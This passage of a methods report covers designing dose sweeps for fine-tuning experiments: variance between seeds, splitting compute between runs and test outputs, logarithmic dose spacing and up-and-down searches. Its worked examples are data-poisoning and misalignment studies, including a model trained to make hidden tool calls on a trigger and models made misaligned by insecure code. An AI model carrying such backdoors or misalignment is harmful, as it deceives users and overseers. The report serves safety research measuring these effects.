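A seed's success seems to come from the combination of its starting weights and data order. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on statements about the relative positions of cities, then fine-tuned each one to calculate a new kind of angle. All the models had nearly the same pretraining loss, yet their accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park then took ten of the seeds, paired each one's starting weights with the data orders of the other nine, and pretrained the 90 resulting models. A seed's original accuracy predicted neither how well its starting weights did with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) nor how well its data order did with other starting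 weights (0.02).

Most researchers can vary only the fine-tuning seed, which may matter less than the pretraining seed. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their pretrained models with 14 data orders each, and the choice of pretrained model accounted for 90% of the variance in accuracy. They had picked those seven to cover the range from worst to best, which inflates the figure, but it was still 74% for 43 randomly chosen models.

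*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with much larger models. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B with three seeds each and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts an answer towards it. The biases varied slightly more between seeds than factual knowledge did, but models with the same pretraining still resembled each other more than models that shared only their fine-tuning data. A tipping dose averaged over fine-tuning seeds therefore describes one pretrained model, and repeating the pretraining with another seed might change the dose.

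### Why runs disagree most near the tipping dose

Seeds matter most when a model is close to the border between success and failure. Of Yang and Park's seven models, the three borderline ones varied by 17 to 21 percentage points across the 14 fine-tuning seeds, while the four that clearly succeeded or clearly failed varied by only 3 to 11 points.

Lelle's sweep shows the same pattern. Averaging the variances of neighbouring doses gives a standard deviation between runs of about 10 points at 15–17 poisoned examples, 19 points at 18–22 and 6 points at 23–24. (These figures are not Lelle's. They include a correction for having only three seeds per dose, which raises the published values by a factor of 1.22.)

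A simple model explains the peak. Suppose that every seed has its own tipping dose, and that these are scattered around the average with standard deviation *τ* on the logarithm of dose. Where the response curve is flat, moving it slightly left or right changes nothing. Where it is steep, the same small shift changes the response a lot:

spread in response ≈ slope of the curve × *τ*

The slope of a probit curve at its midpoint is about 0.4/*w*, where *w* is the transition width. Lelle's width of 0.24 gives a slope of 1.7, so a spread of about 18 points (what remains of the 19 after removing the noise of testing on 60 prompts) implies a *τ* of roughly 0.1, meaning that the seeds' tipping doses differ by only about 10%, or two poisoned examples out of 18.

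The spread at any single dose is much less certain than this overall pattern. Lelle's published standard deviation falls from 22 points at 22 examples to 2 points at 23, but this is weak evidence that training suddenly becomes reliable there. If the true spread were the same at all ten doses, a ratio that large would still appear between some pair of neighbouring doses in roughly one sweep out of five.

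### When runs split into two groups

Under the same model, the distribution of responses at the average tipping dose depends on how *τ* compares with *w*ₛ, the transition width of a single seed's curve. This width is smaller than the width *w* of the average curve because *w*² = *w*ₛ² + *τ*². If *τ* is smaller than *w*ₛ, most runs give middling responses. If the two are equal, every response from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If *τ* is larger, the responses cluster near 0% and 100%, and few are close to the average. Lelle's data fall in the first case, with a *τ* of about 0.1 and a *w*ₛ of about 0.22.

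In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on the same data with different seeds can split into two groups. They gave the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B new random weights, then trained the model further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds for each proportion of questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most models scored near 0% because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, one group still scored near 0%, while another scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher.

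The split also appeared in a continuous measure, the loss on the correct answer, so it was not just a product of counting answers as right or wrong. A statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution for this loss. However, randomising the top of a finished model disturbs it more than changing an ordinary fine-tuning seed does, so we cannot infer from these results how common splits are in normal fine-tuning.

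Zhao and colleagues also trained small models on addition, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. As model size increased, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the average score and the proportion of successful runs rose gradually. One run per size would therefore tend to show a jump at a size that depends on the seed. The same can happen in a sweep over doses, so a researcher who sees a jump needs more seeds to tell whether the response curve itself is steep.

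When runs split between two outcomes, the average describes almost none of the models. An average response of 50% could mean that every model misbehaves half the time, or that half of the models misbehave nearly always and the rest almost never. These cases call for different precautions, so publishing the result of every run is worthwhile. Itzhak and colleagues summarised their three seeds partly by majority vote on the direction of each bias, which shows the direction in a typical run but not the strength.

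### How little two or three seeds show

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks comparing datasets and recipes for fine-tuning models to reason in Greek, mostly with one run each. They then trained one configuration with three seeds and got benchmark scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than every difference they had been interpreting, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

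The standard deviation of those scores is 4.4 points, but three runs give only a very imprecise estimate. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, or 0.52 to 6.3 times the observed value. The normal assumption is also doubtful, since two good runs and one bad one could equally well come from scores that fall into two separate groups.

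The average of three runs is also imprecise. Its 95% interval extends 2.5 observed standard deviations either way, partly because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. At 18 poisoned examples, Lelle's three runs averaged 46%, and on their own they would be compatible with a true average anywhere from 3% to 88%. The tipping dose is known much more precisely only because the fitted curve combines all ten doses. Five runs with the same observed spread would halve the width of the interval, so the fourth and fifth runs are especially worthwhile when a researcher has to judge one dose by itself.

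Getting the same result from every seed can also be misleading. If a behaviour appears in 20% of runs, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that none of three seeds will show it. It takes 14 seeds to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even when the behaviour appears in half of runs, three seeds will all give the same result a quarter of the time.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* gives a broader view of how results vary between seeds. For each of 12 open models, it uses a 10-point alignment score to compare a copy fine-tuned on insecure code with one fine-tuned on secure code. Eleven of the models have results for two seeds, and six of those are shown here. Positive numbers mean that insecure code made the model more misaligned, and *p* is the probability that noise from sampling answers would alone produce a difference at least that large.

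| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (*p* < 0.001) | +4.42 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (*p* < 0.001) | +1.21 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (*p* = 0.051) | +2.06 (*p* < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (*p* = 0.205) | +2.29 (*p* = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (*p* = 0.192) | +1.00 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (*p* = 0.057) | −0.37 (*p* = 0.038) |

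Three models became significantly more misaligned with only one of their seeds, and the paper classes them as inconsistent. Llama-3.1-70B is in this group partly because a *p* of 0.051 just misses the significance cut-off. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is more worrying because its effect changes sign between seeds, so a researcher who ran only the second seed could have reported that insecure code made the model safer. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a similar reversal, in which an effect of reinforcement learning was positive for two seeds and negative for the third, even though each result was statistically significant.

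The *p*-values are misleading because they treat each trained model as fixed. They test whether these two models differ, not whether training on insecure code would make a difference again with another seed. The eleven pairs imply a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for a single seed's result (this calculation is not in the paper, and the figure includes sampling noise). Compared with that, the effects in DeepSeek-V3.1 are large, but a difference of 0.3 in one pair of runs is very little evidence of an effect.

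Combining many small groups in this way is the best way to compensate for having few seeds per dose. Two seeds for each of eleven models give a 95% interval for the common standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.7 times the estimate, far narrower than the interval from three seeds of one model. The method assumes that the spread is similar across groups, which in a dose sweep is reasonable for neighbouring doses but not for the whole curve.

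An estimate of how much one behaviour varies between runs can't be used for another. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs, the length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, while the share of answers that ignored the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%.

### Dividing a budget between runs and test outputs

Suppose a researcher trains *R* models at one dose and tests each on *m* outputs. The measured average has two sources of error. Runs differ, with between-run variance *σ*_b², and the outputs of each run are only a sample, with variance *σ*_w² per output. If the runs are independent and each is tested on its own random sample of prompts, the variance of the average is

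Var = *σ*_b²/*R* + *σ*_w²/(*Rm*)

More outputs reduce only the second term, while more runs reduce both. If a run costs *c*_r and an output costs *c*_o, the total cost is *R*(*c*_r + *m c*_o). Multiplying the variance by the cost removes *R*:

Var × cost = (*σ*_b² + *σ*_w²/*m*)(*c*_r + *m c*_o)

Only two terms of this product depend on *m*. One is *σ*_b² *c*_o *m*, which grows with *m*, and the other is *σ*_w² *c*_r/*m*, which shrinks. The product is smallest where they are equal:

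*m*\* = √( (*c*_r/*c*_o) × (*σ*_w²/*σ*_b²) )

The best number of outputs to test per run does not depend on the budget, so a researcher with more compute should train more models and test the same number of outputs from each.

This example uses Lelle's runs at 18 poisoned examples, though the calculation is not Lelle's. After the small-sample correction, the variance between the three measured responses is 0.029. An output either shows the behaviour or doesn't, so *σ*_w² is about 0.22 when the average response is 46%. With 60 prompts, sampling contributes 0.22/60, or about 0.004, which leaves 0.025 for *σ*_b². If a run uses as much of the budget as 1,000 outputs, *m*\* is about 94.

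The total compute needed changes little near the best number of outputs per run. At that ratio, 60 outputs per run would need only 2% more compute for the same precision, and 300 would need 12% more. Testing 1,000 outputs per run would need about 70% more, because it doubles the compute for each run and hardly improves precision.

The cost ratio of 1,000 is an assumption. Lelle's models were trained for 200 steps of 16 examples and answered each test prompt with a single word, so their ratio was probably nearer 10,000. That raises *m*\* to about 300, although using 60 outputs per run would be only about 9% less efficient. Runs hardly differ on the floor or ceiling of a curve, so *σ*_b² is small there and the best number of outputs per run is higher. The researcher may need many outputs there anyway to detect a rare behaviour.

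Sampling more outputs from each model cannot make up for training too few models with different seeds. With three models and 60 outputs from each, the standard error of the average at 18 examples is 9.8 percentage points. Unlimited outputs from the same three models would reduce it only to 9.1, whereas adding three more models with 60 outputs each would reduce it to 6.9.

Most experiments, including Lelle's, test every model on the same prompts. If those prompts happen to be unusually easy to subvert, every run's measured response will be too high, and adding seeds will not correct it. The remedy is to use more prompts, which costs little. Using the same prompts does help when the researcher compares two doses, because much of the error is then the same for both.

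### Repeated doses, fresh seeds or the same seeds throughout

A researcher with a budget of, say, 30 runs can train three seeds at each of ten doses, or use 30 different doses with one new seed each. For locating the tipping dose, the two plans are nearly equivalent. If the response curve is close to a straight line around the target level, the variance of the estimated tipping dose (on a logarithmic scale) is approximately

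(*σ*²/*b*²) × [ 1/*N* + (*x*₀ − *x̄*)²/*S* ]

Here *N* is the number of runs, *σ*² is the variance of a single run's measured response, and *b* is the slope. The tipping dose is *x*₀, the average dose is *x̄*, and *S* is the sum of squared distances of the doses from their average. The formula accounts for which doses the runs use, but repeating a dose has no benefit beyond its effect on *N*, *x̄* and *S*.

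A fresh seed at every new dose therefore suits an adaptive search. The researcher can move after each result, and an unlucky seed affects only one dose. The drawback is that interpreting the results depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The dip in Lelle's average response at 22 examples looks like chance because the three runs there differ widely. With one run per dose, the researcher could not have told whether the same dip was a bad seed, a real fall in the curve or a split in the outcomes.

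Repeating seeds at a dose is the better choice when the spread matters or when the curve might have an odd shape. It gives an average and a spread at that dose without assuming anything about the other doses. It also suits decisions about one particular dose, such as whether a dataset with a known amount of bad data is safe to use. A sensible compromise is to search with fresh seeds, then use the remaining runs for repeats close to the estimated tipping dose.

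Researchers who do repeat doses have to choose between new seeds each time and the same few seeds throughout. Lelle used seeds 42, 1 and 2 at all ten doses of the fine sweep. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the responses that one seed gives at different doses. With *R* seeds at each dose, and ignoring sampling noise, the variance of the difference between two doses is

2*σ*_b²(1 − *ρ*)/*R*

so reusing seeds makes comparisons more precise whenever *ρ* is positive. This helps with measuring how steep the curve is, or how much a change of recipe moves it.

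Reuse has the opposite effect on the position of the curve. If the three seeds all happen to be susceptible, the whole curve moves to the left, and adding doses does not bring it back. With *K* doses, the variance of the curve's average height is larger than with fresh seeds by a factor of

1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*

If the doses are spread evenly around the tipping dose, the variance of its estimate grows by about the same factor. With ten doses and, for illustration, a *ρ* of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. Thirty runs that reuse three seeds across the ten doses would then locate the tipping dose about as well as eight runs that each use a new seed.

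Nobody seems to have measured *ρ* for a dose sweep, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In Lelle's 7-billion-parameter models, the seed had a persistent effect on the adapter, with one summary of the weights lower for seed 1 than for the other two main seeds at every dose they shared. The responses are less informative. In the sweep on the smaller model, the ten average responses scatter around the fitted curve by about 7 points, compared with the 8 or 9 expected from independent seeds. That is compatible with a *ρ* of zero, but also with one as high as 0.8 (a rough calculation, not Lelle's).

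Other results suggest that a seed number means little outside its original setting. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five seeds on two collections of language tests and found that none did better throughout, including 42, which has a reputation for being lucky. Zhao and colleagues point out that the same seed produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes. Similarly, adding examples to a dataset in a dose sweep usually changes how the same seed shuffles all of it.

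A researcher who wants matched runs therefore has to arrange the matching deliberately. One way is to shuffle the candidate examples once for each seed, then use the first 15, the first 16 and so on, so that each dose includes all the examples in the dose below it. If the aim is only to locate the tipping dose, fresh seeds are safer, because they work as well as matched runs when *ρ* is zero and much better when it is large.

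Checkpoints saved from the same run are not independent repeats, because they share its starting weights, data order and other chance effects. Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of their models from a much earlier pretraining checkpoint, chosen so that all had the same loss. The results correlated at 0.84 with those from the final checkpoints, so a model that did poorly by chance at the end had usually done poorly at the earlier checkpoint too.

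In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the fine-tuning runs on insecure code lasted about 40 steps, with a checkpoint every few steps. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Saving more checkpoints would have located the change more precisely within each run, but a second seed was needed to find that the timing could differ by a factor of two.

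## Spacing doses on a logarithmic scale

Before the first run, a researcher may not know whether the tipping dose is closer to ten examples or ten thousand. In the experiments described above, it was about 6 poisoned examples for Lelle's larger model and about 70,000 number lists for Gemma-3-4b-it. Over a range that wide, doses should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so that they rise by equal ratios (10, 20, 40, 80) rather than equal differences (10, 20, 30, 40).

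### Why equal ratios

Suppose the tipping dose lies somewhere between 10 and 10,000 examples and the budget allows 32 doses. With equal differences, the doses are about 322 examples apart. A tipping dose in the lowest interval, from 10 to 332, is then uncertain by a factor of 33, while one in the highest interval is known to within about 3%. With equal ratios, every interval spans the same factor, so the relative error is the same everywhere. The number of intervals is

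ln(highest dose / lowest dose) / ln(ratio)

A ratio of 1.25 between adjacent doses gives 6.91/0.223, or about 31 intervals, which require 32 doses. Equally spaced doses would have to be 2.5 examples apart to be as precise at the low end, and covering the range would take about 4,000 steps. Nearly all of those steps would fall at high doses, where 2.5 examples more or less make no difference.

If every run showed without error whether its dose was above or below the tipping dose, the researcher would not need all 32 doses. After testing the two ends, they could run a binary search on the logarithmic scale, starting at the geometric midpoint, √(10 × 10,000) ≈ 316. Five such runs would narrow the range containing the tipping dose to a factor of 1.24.

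Halving the range on an ordinary scale would start at 5,005 instead. It would take 12 runs to locate a tipping dose of 18 to within a factor of 1.25, but only three for a tipping dose of 8,000. The logarithmic scale is therefore better when the researcher thinks the tipping dose is about equally likely to fall within each factor of ten, and worse when there is good reason to expect a high dose. The choice hardly matters within a narrow range. Lelle's fine sweep, for example, went from 15 to 24 examples in steps of one, so the ratio between neighbouring doses fell only from 1.07 to 1.04.

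Spacing doses by equal ratios also suits the shape of the curves, because a transition at a high dose tends to be wider in absolute terms. The transition width is about 5 examples in Lelle's sweep on the smaller model and about 50,000 number lists for Gemma, but expressed as factors, the widths are 1.3 and 1.7. Two curves are weak evidence, but toxicologists have more. In *An Up-and-Down Procedure for Acute Toxicity Testing*, Bruce (1985) fitted probit curves to 42 studies of household products and their ingredients in rats. The dose that killed half the animals varied at least thirtyfold between studies, and the width of the curve on a logarithmic scale showed no relation to that dose.

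### Choosing the ratio

Dixon and Mood, the statisticians who published the up-and-down method for testing explosives in 1948, advised a step about equal to the transition width. Their estimation method still works if the step is between half and twice that width. For a transition whose width is a factor of 1.3, close to the one in Lelle's sweep, the ratio between successive doses can be from 1.14 to 1.69.

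The table shows what different ratios would give for such a transition, as calculated for this report assuming a probit curve that rises from 0% to 100%.

| Ratio between doses | Step, in transition widths | Doses needed from 10 to 10,000 | Average number of doses with a response of 20–80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 | 0.5 | 54 | 3.4 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 28 | 1.7 |
| 1.69 | 2 | 15 | 0.8 |
| 3.16 | 4.4 | 7 | 0.4 |

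The last row corresponds to the default in the OECD's *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2022), or Test Guideline 425, an international standard for estimating the dose of a poison that would kill half of the animals. Laboratories dose one animal at a time and apply the simple up-and-down rule to a fixed ladder of doses. The default ladder is 1.75, 5.5, 17.5, 55, 175, 550 and 2,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Each dose is about 3.2 (√10) times the one before, or half a unit higher on a base-10 logarithmic scale, except for 2,000, which is a limit on testing.

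Like Dixon and Mood, the OECD aims to make the ratio between successive doses equal to one transition width. If nothing better is known, it assumes a width of 0.5 base-10 log units, a factor of 3.2. It recommends smaller ratios for steeper curves, and its table of alternative dose ladders goes down to a ratio of about 1.33. A transition whose width is a factor of 1.3 is slightly sharper than the steepest case in that table.

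Bruce had recommended a ratio of 1.3 for the same kind of test. The widths in the 42 rat studies averaged 0.121 base-10 units, a factor of 1.32, and the widest was 0.237, less than half of what the OECD assumes. The two recommendations differ mainly in what they assume the researcher knows at the start. Bruce expected a test to need 6 to 10 animals if the first guess was within a factor of 2 of the true value. The OECD's default is for an unknown substance, so the ladder has to cover a thousandfold range and allow for animals that differ widely in tolerance. Computer simulations had suggested that half-log steps from 175 milligrams would work best in that situation.

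A researcher studying a new behaviour, with no similar experiment to go by, is in a situation closer to the OECD's. Fine steps would be slow, because moving up from 10 examples to a tipping dose of 1,000 takes 18 steps at a ratio of 1.3 but only four at 3.16.

A moderate error in the step probably does little harm. Dixon (1965) reported in *The up-and-down method for small samples* that the error of his estimates hardly depended on the spacing of the doses or on the starting dose. Bruce simulated ten experiments and fitted each with different assumed widths. Doubling the assumed width changed the estimated dose by less than 10% in nine of the ten, but it nearly doubled the stated standard error.

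These rules come from tests with yes-or-no results, where the width is the spread of thresholds among animals or explosive charges. A researcher who keeps only a yes-or-no result from each training run should use the spread of tipping doses among seeds. In Lelle's sweep this spread was about 10%, so spacing doses one width apart would mean a ratio of about 1.1 between successive doses. A researcher who keeps the measured response can use the width of the response curve instead, with a ratio near 1.3, because intermediate responses are also informative.

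### A coarse stage followed by a fine one

A half-log ladder usually jumps over a transition as sharp as a factor of 1.3. If the tipping dose is midway between two neighbouring doses, the responses at those doses are about 1% and 99%. The researcher learns that the tipping dose is between them, but not where. An up-and-down search would then alternate between the same two doses, and each further run would add almost no information.

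Whether any dose on the ladder falls within the transition depends on where the ladder starts. On the curve fitted to Lelle's data, doses of 10 and 32 examples would give expected responses of about 1% and 99%. The OECD's numbers, rounded to whole examples, would include 18, where the expected response is 51%.

When all animals survive at one dose and all die at the next, the OECD reports the two doses as an approximate interval, which it considers accurate enough for most practical purposes. Spacing doses by a factor of 3.2 may also be enough for somebody who only wants to know whether a behaviour takes dozens of examples or thousands. A more precise estimate requires a second stage that tests more closely spaced doses between the two that bracket the change.

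For the range from 10 to 10,000, a half-log ladder has seven doses: 10, 32, 100, 316, 1,000, 3,162 and 10,000. Suppose the response is near zero at 100 and near 100% at 316. Four more doses, at 126, 158, 200 and 251, divide that interval so that each dose is about 1.26 times the previous one. The two stages use 11 doses in total, whereas a single grid with the finer spacing across the whole range would need 31. Lelle's experiment also had two stages, with six widely spaced doses followed by ten close together.

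One run per dose is usually enough in the coarse stage. If tipping doses differ by about 10% between seeds, runs with different seeds will disagree about whether the behaviour has changed only at doses very close to the tipping dose, and most doses on a half-log ladder are not that close. If a coarse dose gives an intermediate response, the tipping dose is probably nearby, and the fine stage should test doses both above and below that coarse dose. A range that started or ended there might exclude the tipping dose.

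The step can also shrink gradually. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) reviews methods for hearing tests. When little is known about the position or width of the curve, it recommends starting with large steps, because small ones would waste observations on the way to the threshold, and then reducing them so that fewer observations fall too far from it. Levitt describes a scheme by Robbins and Monro in which the step on trial *n* is proportional to 1/*n*.

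Kaernbach (2009) described a simpler rule in a message to a mailing list on hearing research, *Re: Usual settings for the transformed up-down procedure*. The rule halves the step after the second change of direction and again after the fourth. Applied to the logarithm of dose, it would reduce the ratio between successive doses from 3.16 to 1.78 and then to 1.33, which is close to the width of Lelle's transition.

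Bruce also considered a method with changing steps, but decided that the gain was too small to justify the extra complexity. That is reasonable when the first guess is within a factor of 2 of the true value, because the search then starts at the fine stage. The argument is weaker when the possible doses span a thousandfold range.

### When a higher dose costs more

All of this assumes that every run takes the same amount of compute, which is true when only the data mixture changes or when every run has the same number of steps. If the researcher adds examples to a clean dataset and keeps the number of passes fixed, compute is proportional to the total number of clean and added examples, so it barely increases until the added examples are a sizeable fraction of the whole.

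The dose can also be the length of training. If the tipping dose is 1,000 steps and the range extends to 50,000, a single run at the top takes 50 times as much compute as a run at the tipping dose. Starting at the bottom and doubling the length until the response passes the target level takes much less compute.

If each length needs its own run, the whole search takes less than four times as much training as one run at the tipping dose. The last length tested, *D*, is less than twice the tipping dose, because *D*/2 was too short. The earlier runs, *D*/2 + *D*/4 + …, add up to less than *D*, so the total is less than 2*D*. Starting from 50 steps in the example above, the runs would last 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps, a total of 3,150, or 3.15 times the tipping dose.

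With a general ratio *r* in place of 2, the same argument gives a worst case of

*r*²/(*r* − 1)

times the tipping dose. This is smallest at *r* = 2, so no other fixed ratio has a better guarantee. A ratio of 3.16 costs up to 4.6 times the tipping dose, and a ratio of 1.3 up to 5.6 times. If the tipping dose is equally likely to be anywhere between the last two lengths on a logarithmic scale, the average cost is about *r*/ln *r*, which is 2.9 for doubling and 2.7 for a ratio of 3.16. The larger ratio is slightly cheaper on average but leaves a wider bracket to search. After doubling, two halvings of the bracket narrow it to a factor of 1.19 and cost at most another 2.6 times the tipping dose.

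If the behaviour never appears, doubling could continue indefinitely, so the researcher should fix a maximum run length beforehand. If the behaviour still hasn't appeared at that maximum, the total length of all the runs will be less than twice that of the longest.

### Where a logarithmic scale misleads

A dose of zero cannot be placed on a logarithmic scale, because zero has no logarithm. Some analysts add a small constant to every dose or treat zero as a tiny dose such as 0.01. Either method can distort the fitted curve, because the position of the zero dose then depends on an arbitrary number. It is better to estimate the floor of the response curve from separate control runs at zero dose. Two or three control runs may be enough if each has many test outputs.

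Logarithmic spacing also works poorly for shares near 100%. On a logarithmic scale, 90% and 99% are almost the same dose, although the data at 90% contain ten times as much clean material. A half-log ladder that starts at 1% goes from 32% straight to 100%, so it would have skipped both the region where Ouyang and colleagues' finance models became misaligned and the change Kaplan saw between 75% and 90%.

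The log-odds scale treats both ends alike. For a share *p*, the log-odds are

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

which is the logarithm of the number of harmful examples divided by the number of clean ones. For small shares this is almost identical to ln *p*. Equal steps on this scale, again with a ratio of 3.16, give shares of about 1%, 3%, 9%, 24%, 50%, 76%, 91%, 97% and 99%. A share of 100% is infinitely far away, just as zero is, and needs its own runs.

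The clean remainder can determine what the model learns, as Clarke and colleagues found with their number lists. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a different effect of the clean data, in an experiment that trained Qwen3-4B to make hidden tool calls in response to a trigger. Its 161 runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, determined whether the model learned the behaviour. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behaviour stayed tied to its trigger in only 7 of 27 runs.

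A researcher who measured only the response to the trigger would miss that change. Experiments like this one should space the count on a logarithmic scale and the mixture proportion on a log-odds scale, and should test each model with and without the trigger.

Doses must be whole numbers of examples, which limits precision at the bottom of the range. A ladder that starts at one example and rises by a ratio of 1.25 has 11 doses up to 9 examples, but rounding leaves only eight different ones, with 1 appearing twice and 2 three times. Below four examples, neighbouring counts differ by a factor of at least 1.33, so no design can locate a tipping dose there to within a factor of 1.25. The researcher can only report, for example, that two examples are too few and three are enough. Any fitted curve should use the rounded doses, since those are what the models received.

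With so few examples, the results may also depend heavily on which ones the seed selects. This could explain why Lelle's three runs of the larger model at five examples disagreed so widely. At such low counts, running more seeds per dose is probably a better use of the budget than testing more doses.

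## Up-and-down designs

In an up-and-down design, the result of each run determines the dose for the next. The researcher sets a series of increasing doses, trains one model at one of them and checks whether its response reaches the target level. If it does, the run is *positive* and the next run uses the dose one step lower. If it doesn't, the run is *negative* and the next run uses the dose one step higher. Every run has a new random seed.

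Several groups devised this rule independently in the 1940s. Dixon and Mood published it in 1948 as a way to find the shock that sets off half of all samples of an explosive, and Georg von Békésy had used a similar procedure for hearing tests a year earlier. An explosive sample, like a training run, gives one result at one dose and can't be reused. Oron (2007), in *Up-and-Down and the Percentile-Finding Problem*, writes that the inventors relied on intuition. In 1967, the statistician Tsutakawa became the first to properly identify the sequence of doses as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current state.

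### Why the doses hover around one value

Let *F*(*d*) be the chance that a run at dose *d* is positive. From that dose, the search steps down with probability *F*(*d*) and up with probability 1 − *F*(*d*). It tends to move up from low doses, where nearly every run is negative, and down from high doses, where nearly every run is positive. At the *balance point* between them, a step up is as likely as a step down, so *F*(*d*) = ½. The search therefore stays near the dose at which half of runs reach the target level. This dose can differ slightly from the tipping dose, at which the average response reaches the target level.

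A simple count shows how tightly the doses cluster. Take two neighbouring doses, *d*ᵤ and *d*ᵤ₊₁. After stepping up from the lower to the higher, the search has to step back down before it can make the same upward step again. In a long search, steps up and steps down between the two doses are therefore equally common. If *v*ᵤ is the share of runs at *d*ᵤ, this means that

*v*ᵤ (1 − *F*(*d*ᵤ)) = *v*ᵤ₊₁ *F*(*d*ᵤ₊₁)

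and the ratio of visits is

*v*ᵤ₊₁ / *v*ᵤ = (1 − *F*(*d*ᵤ)) / *F*(*d*ᵤ₊₁)

As the dose rises, the numerator falls and the denominator grows, so the ratio shrinks. It starts above 1 and ends below 1, so visits rise to a single peak and then fall. Oron proves that the peak is at the dose whose *F* is closest to one half. For example, on a ladder of four doses with *F* equal to 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%, the ratios are 3, 1.17 and 0.44. The two middle doses receive 72% of the runs, compared with 50% in a grid sweep with equal runs at each dose.

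These shares apply to a long search. In a short one, they also depend on the starting dose. Oron calculated how many trials it takes for the average dose to move 99% of the way from the bottom of the ladder to its long-run value. With five doses it took 6 to 12 trials, depending on the shape of the curve, and with ten doses it took 12 to 34. A budget may not cover 34 training runs, so it makes sense to cross the low doses in large steps.

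### A replay on measured data

The design can be replayed on Lelle's sweep of poisoned examples, using the measured responses in place of new runs. Suppose the target level is 50%. The search starts at 5 examples and doubles the dose until the first positive run, then changes the dose by a factor of 1.25 at each step.

| Run | Poisoned examples | Measured response | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0% | Up, to 10 |
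| 2 | 10 | 1.7% | Up, to 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 72.8% | Down a smaller step, to 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 30.6% | Up, to 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 72.8% | Down, to 16 |
| 6 | 16 | 30.6% | Up, to 20 |

From here, the search would alternate between 16 and 20 examples. Their geometric mean is 17.9, close to the 18.4 given by linear interpolation between Lelle's averages at 18 and 19 examples. Lelle trained 36 models in the two sweeps, though the aim was to see the whole transition rather than find one point on it.

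The close agreement is partly luck. A search that started at 6 examples would go to 12, 24 and 19, then alternate between 15 and 19. The geometric mean of 15 and 19 is 16.9, which is 8% too low, and further runs at those two doses would not correct the error.

Using the measured rates corrects most of the error. A straight line between the average responses at 16 and 20 examples crosses 50% at 17.8, and a line between those at 15 and 19 crosses 50% at 18.0. The rule needs only a yes or no to choose the next dose, but the researcher can use the measured rates to estimate the tipping dose at the end.

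### What a wrong turn costs

The replay assumes that every run gives the average response for its dose. Real runs scatter, so some would send the search the wrong way. The standard deviation between Lelle's runs, averaged over neighbouring doses, is about 10 percentage points around 16 examples and 19 points around 20. If the scatter is normal, a run at 16 would exceed 50% about 3% of the time, and a run at 20 would fall below 50% about 12% of the time. (These estimates and the ones that follow from them are not Lelle's.) Runs at 5 and 10 examples would almost never send the search the wrong way. In about 26% of searches, at least one of the four later runs would do so.

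A step in the wrong direction usually adds two runs to the search. If a run at 20 examples is negative, the next is at 25, where Lelle's single run gave 100%, and the search then returns to 20. A negative result on the first visit to 20 adds four runs, because the search is still doubling and goes to 40, then has to come down through 32 and 26. In a long search with small steps, about 93% of runs would be at 16 or 20 examples and 6% at 25.

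Training three models at every dose and averaging their results would reduce the chance of a wrong turn at 20 examples from 12% to about 2%. But wrong turns there add only about a quarter of a run per visit on average, while the extra models add two runs. Training one model per dose is therefore the better use of the budget, provided the search can recover from wrong turns, as up-and-down designs can, unlike plain binary search.

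The design is most likely to move the dose in the wrong direction near the balance point, where such errors matter least. At 18 or 19 examples, a run would move the next dose the wrong way nearly 40% of the time, but those doses are within about 3% of the target.

### Aiming at other proportions of runs

Somebody deciding how much bad data to tolerate may find the dose at which one model in five goes wrong more useful than the dose at which half do. Finding that dose means changing the proportion of positive runs at the balance point, but not the target level that makes a run positive.

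One way is to add a biased coin. After a positive run, the search steps down as before. After a negative run, it steps up with probability Γ/(1 − Γ), and otherwise repeats the dose with a new seed. Steps up and down then balance where

(1 − *F*) Γ/(1 − Γ) = *F*

which gives *F* = Γ. For a proportion of 20%, the search steps up after a quarter of the negative runs. The method works for any Γ up to one half, and reversing the rules covers proportions above one half.

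The *k*-in-a-row design needs no coin. The search steps down after any positive run, but steps up only after *k* negative runs in a row at the same dose. Each stay at a dose therefore ends with a step up if the first *k* runs are all negative, which has probability (1 − *F*)*ᵏ*, and with a step down otherwise. The two are equally likely when (1 − *F*)*ᵏ* = ½, so the balance point is at

*F* = 1 − (½)^(1/*k*)

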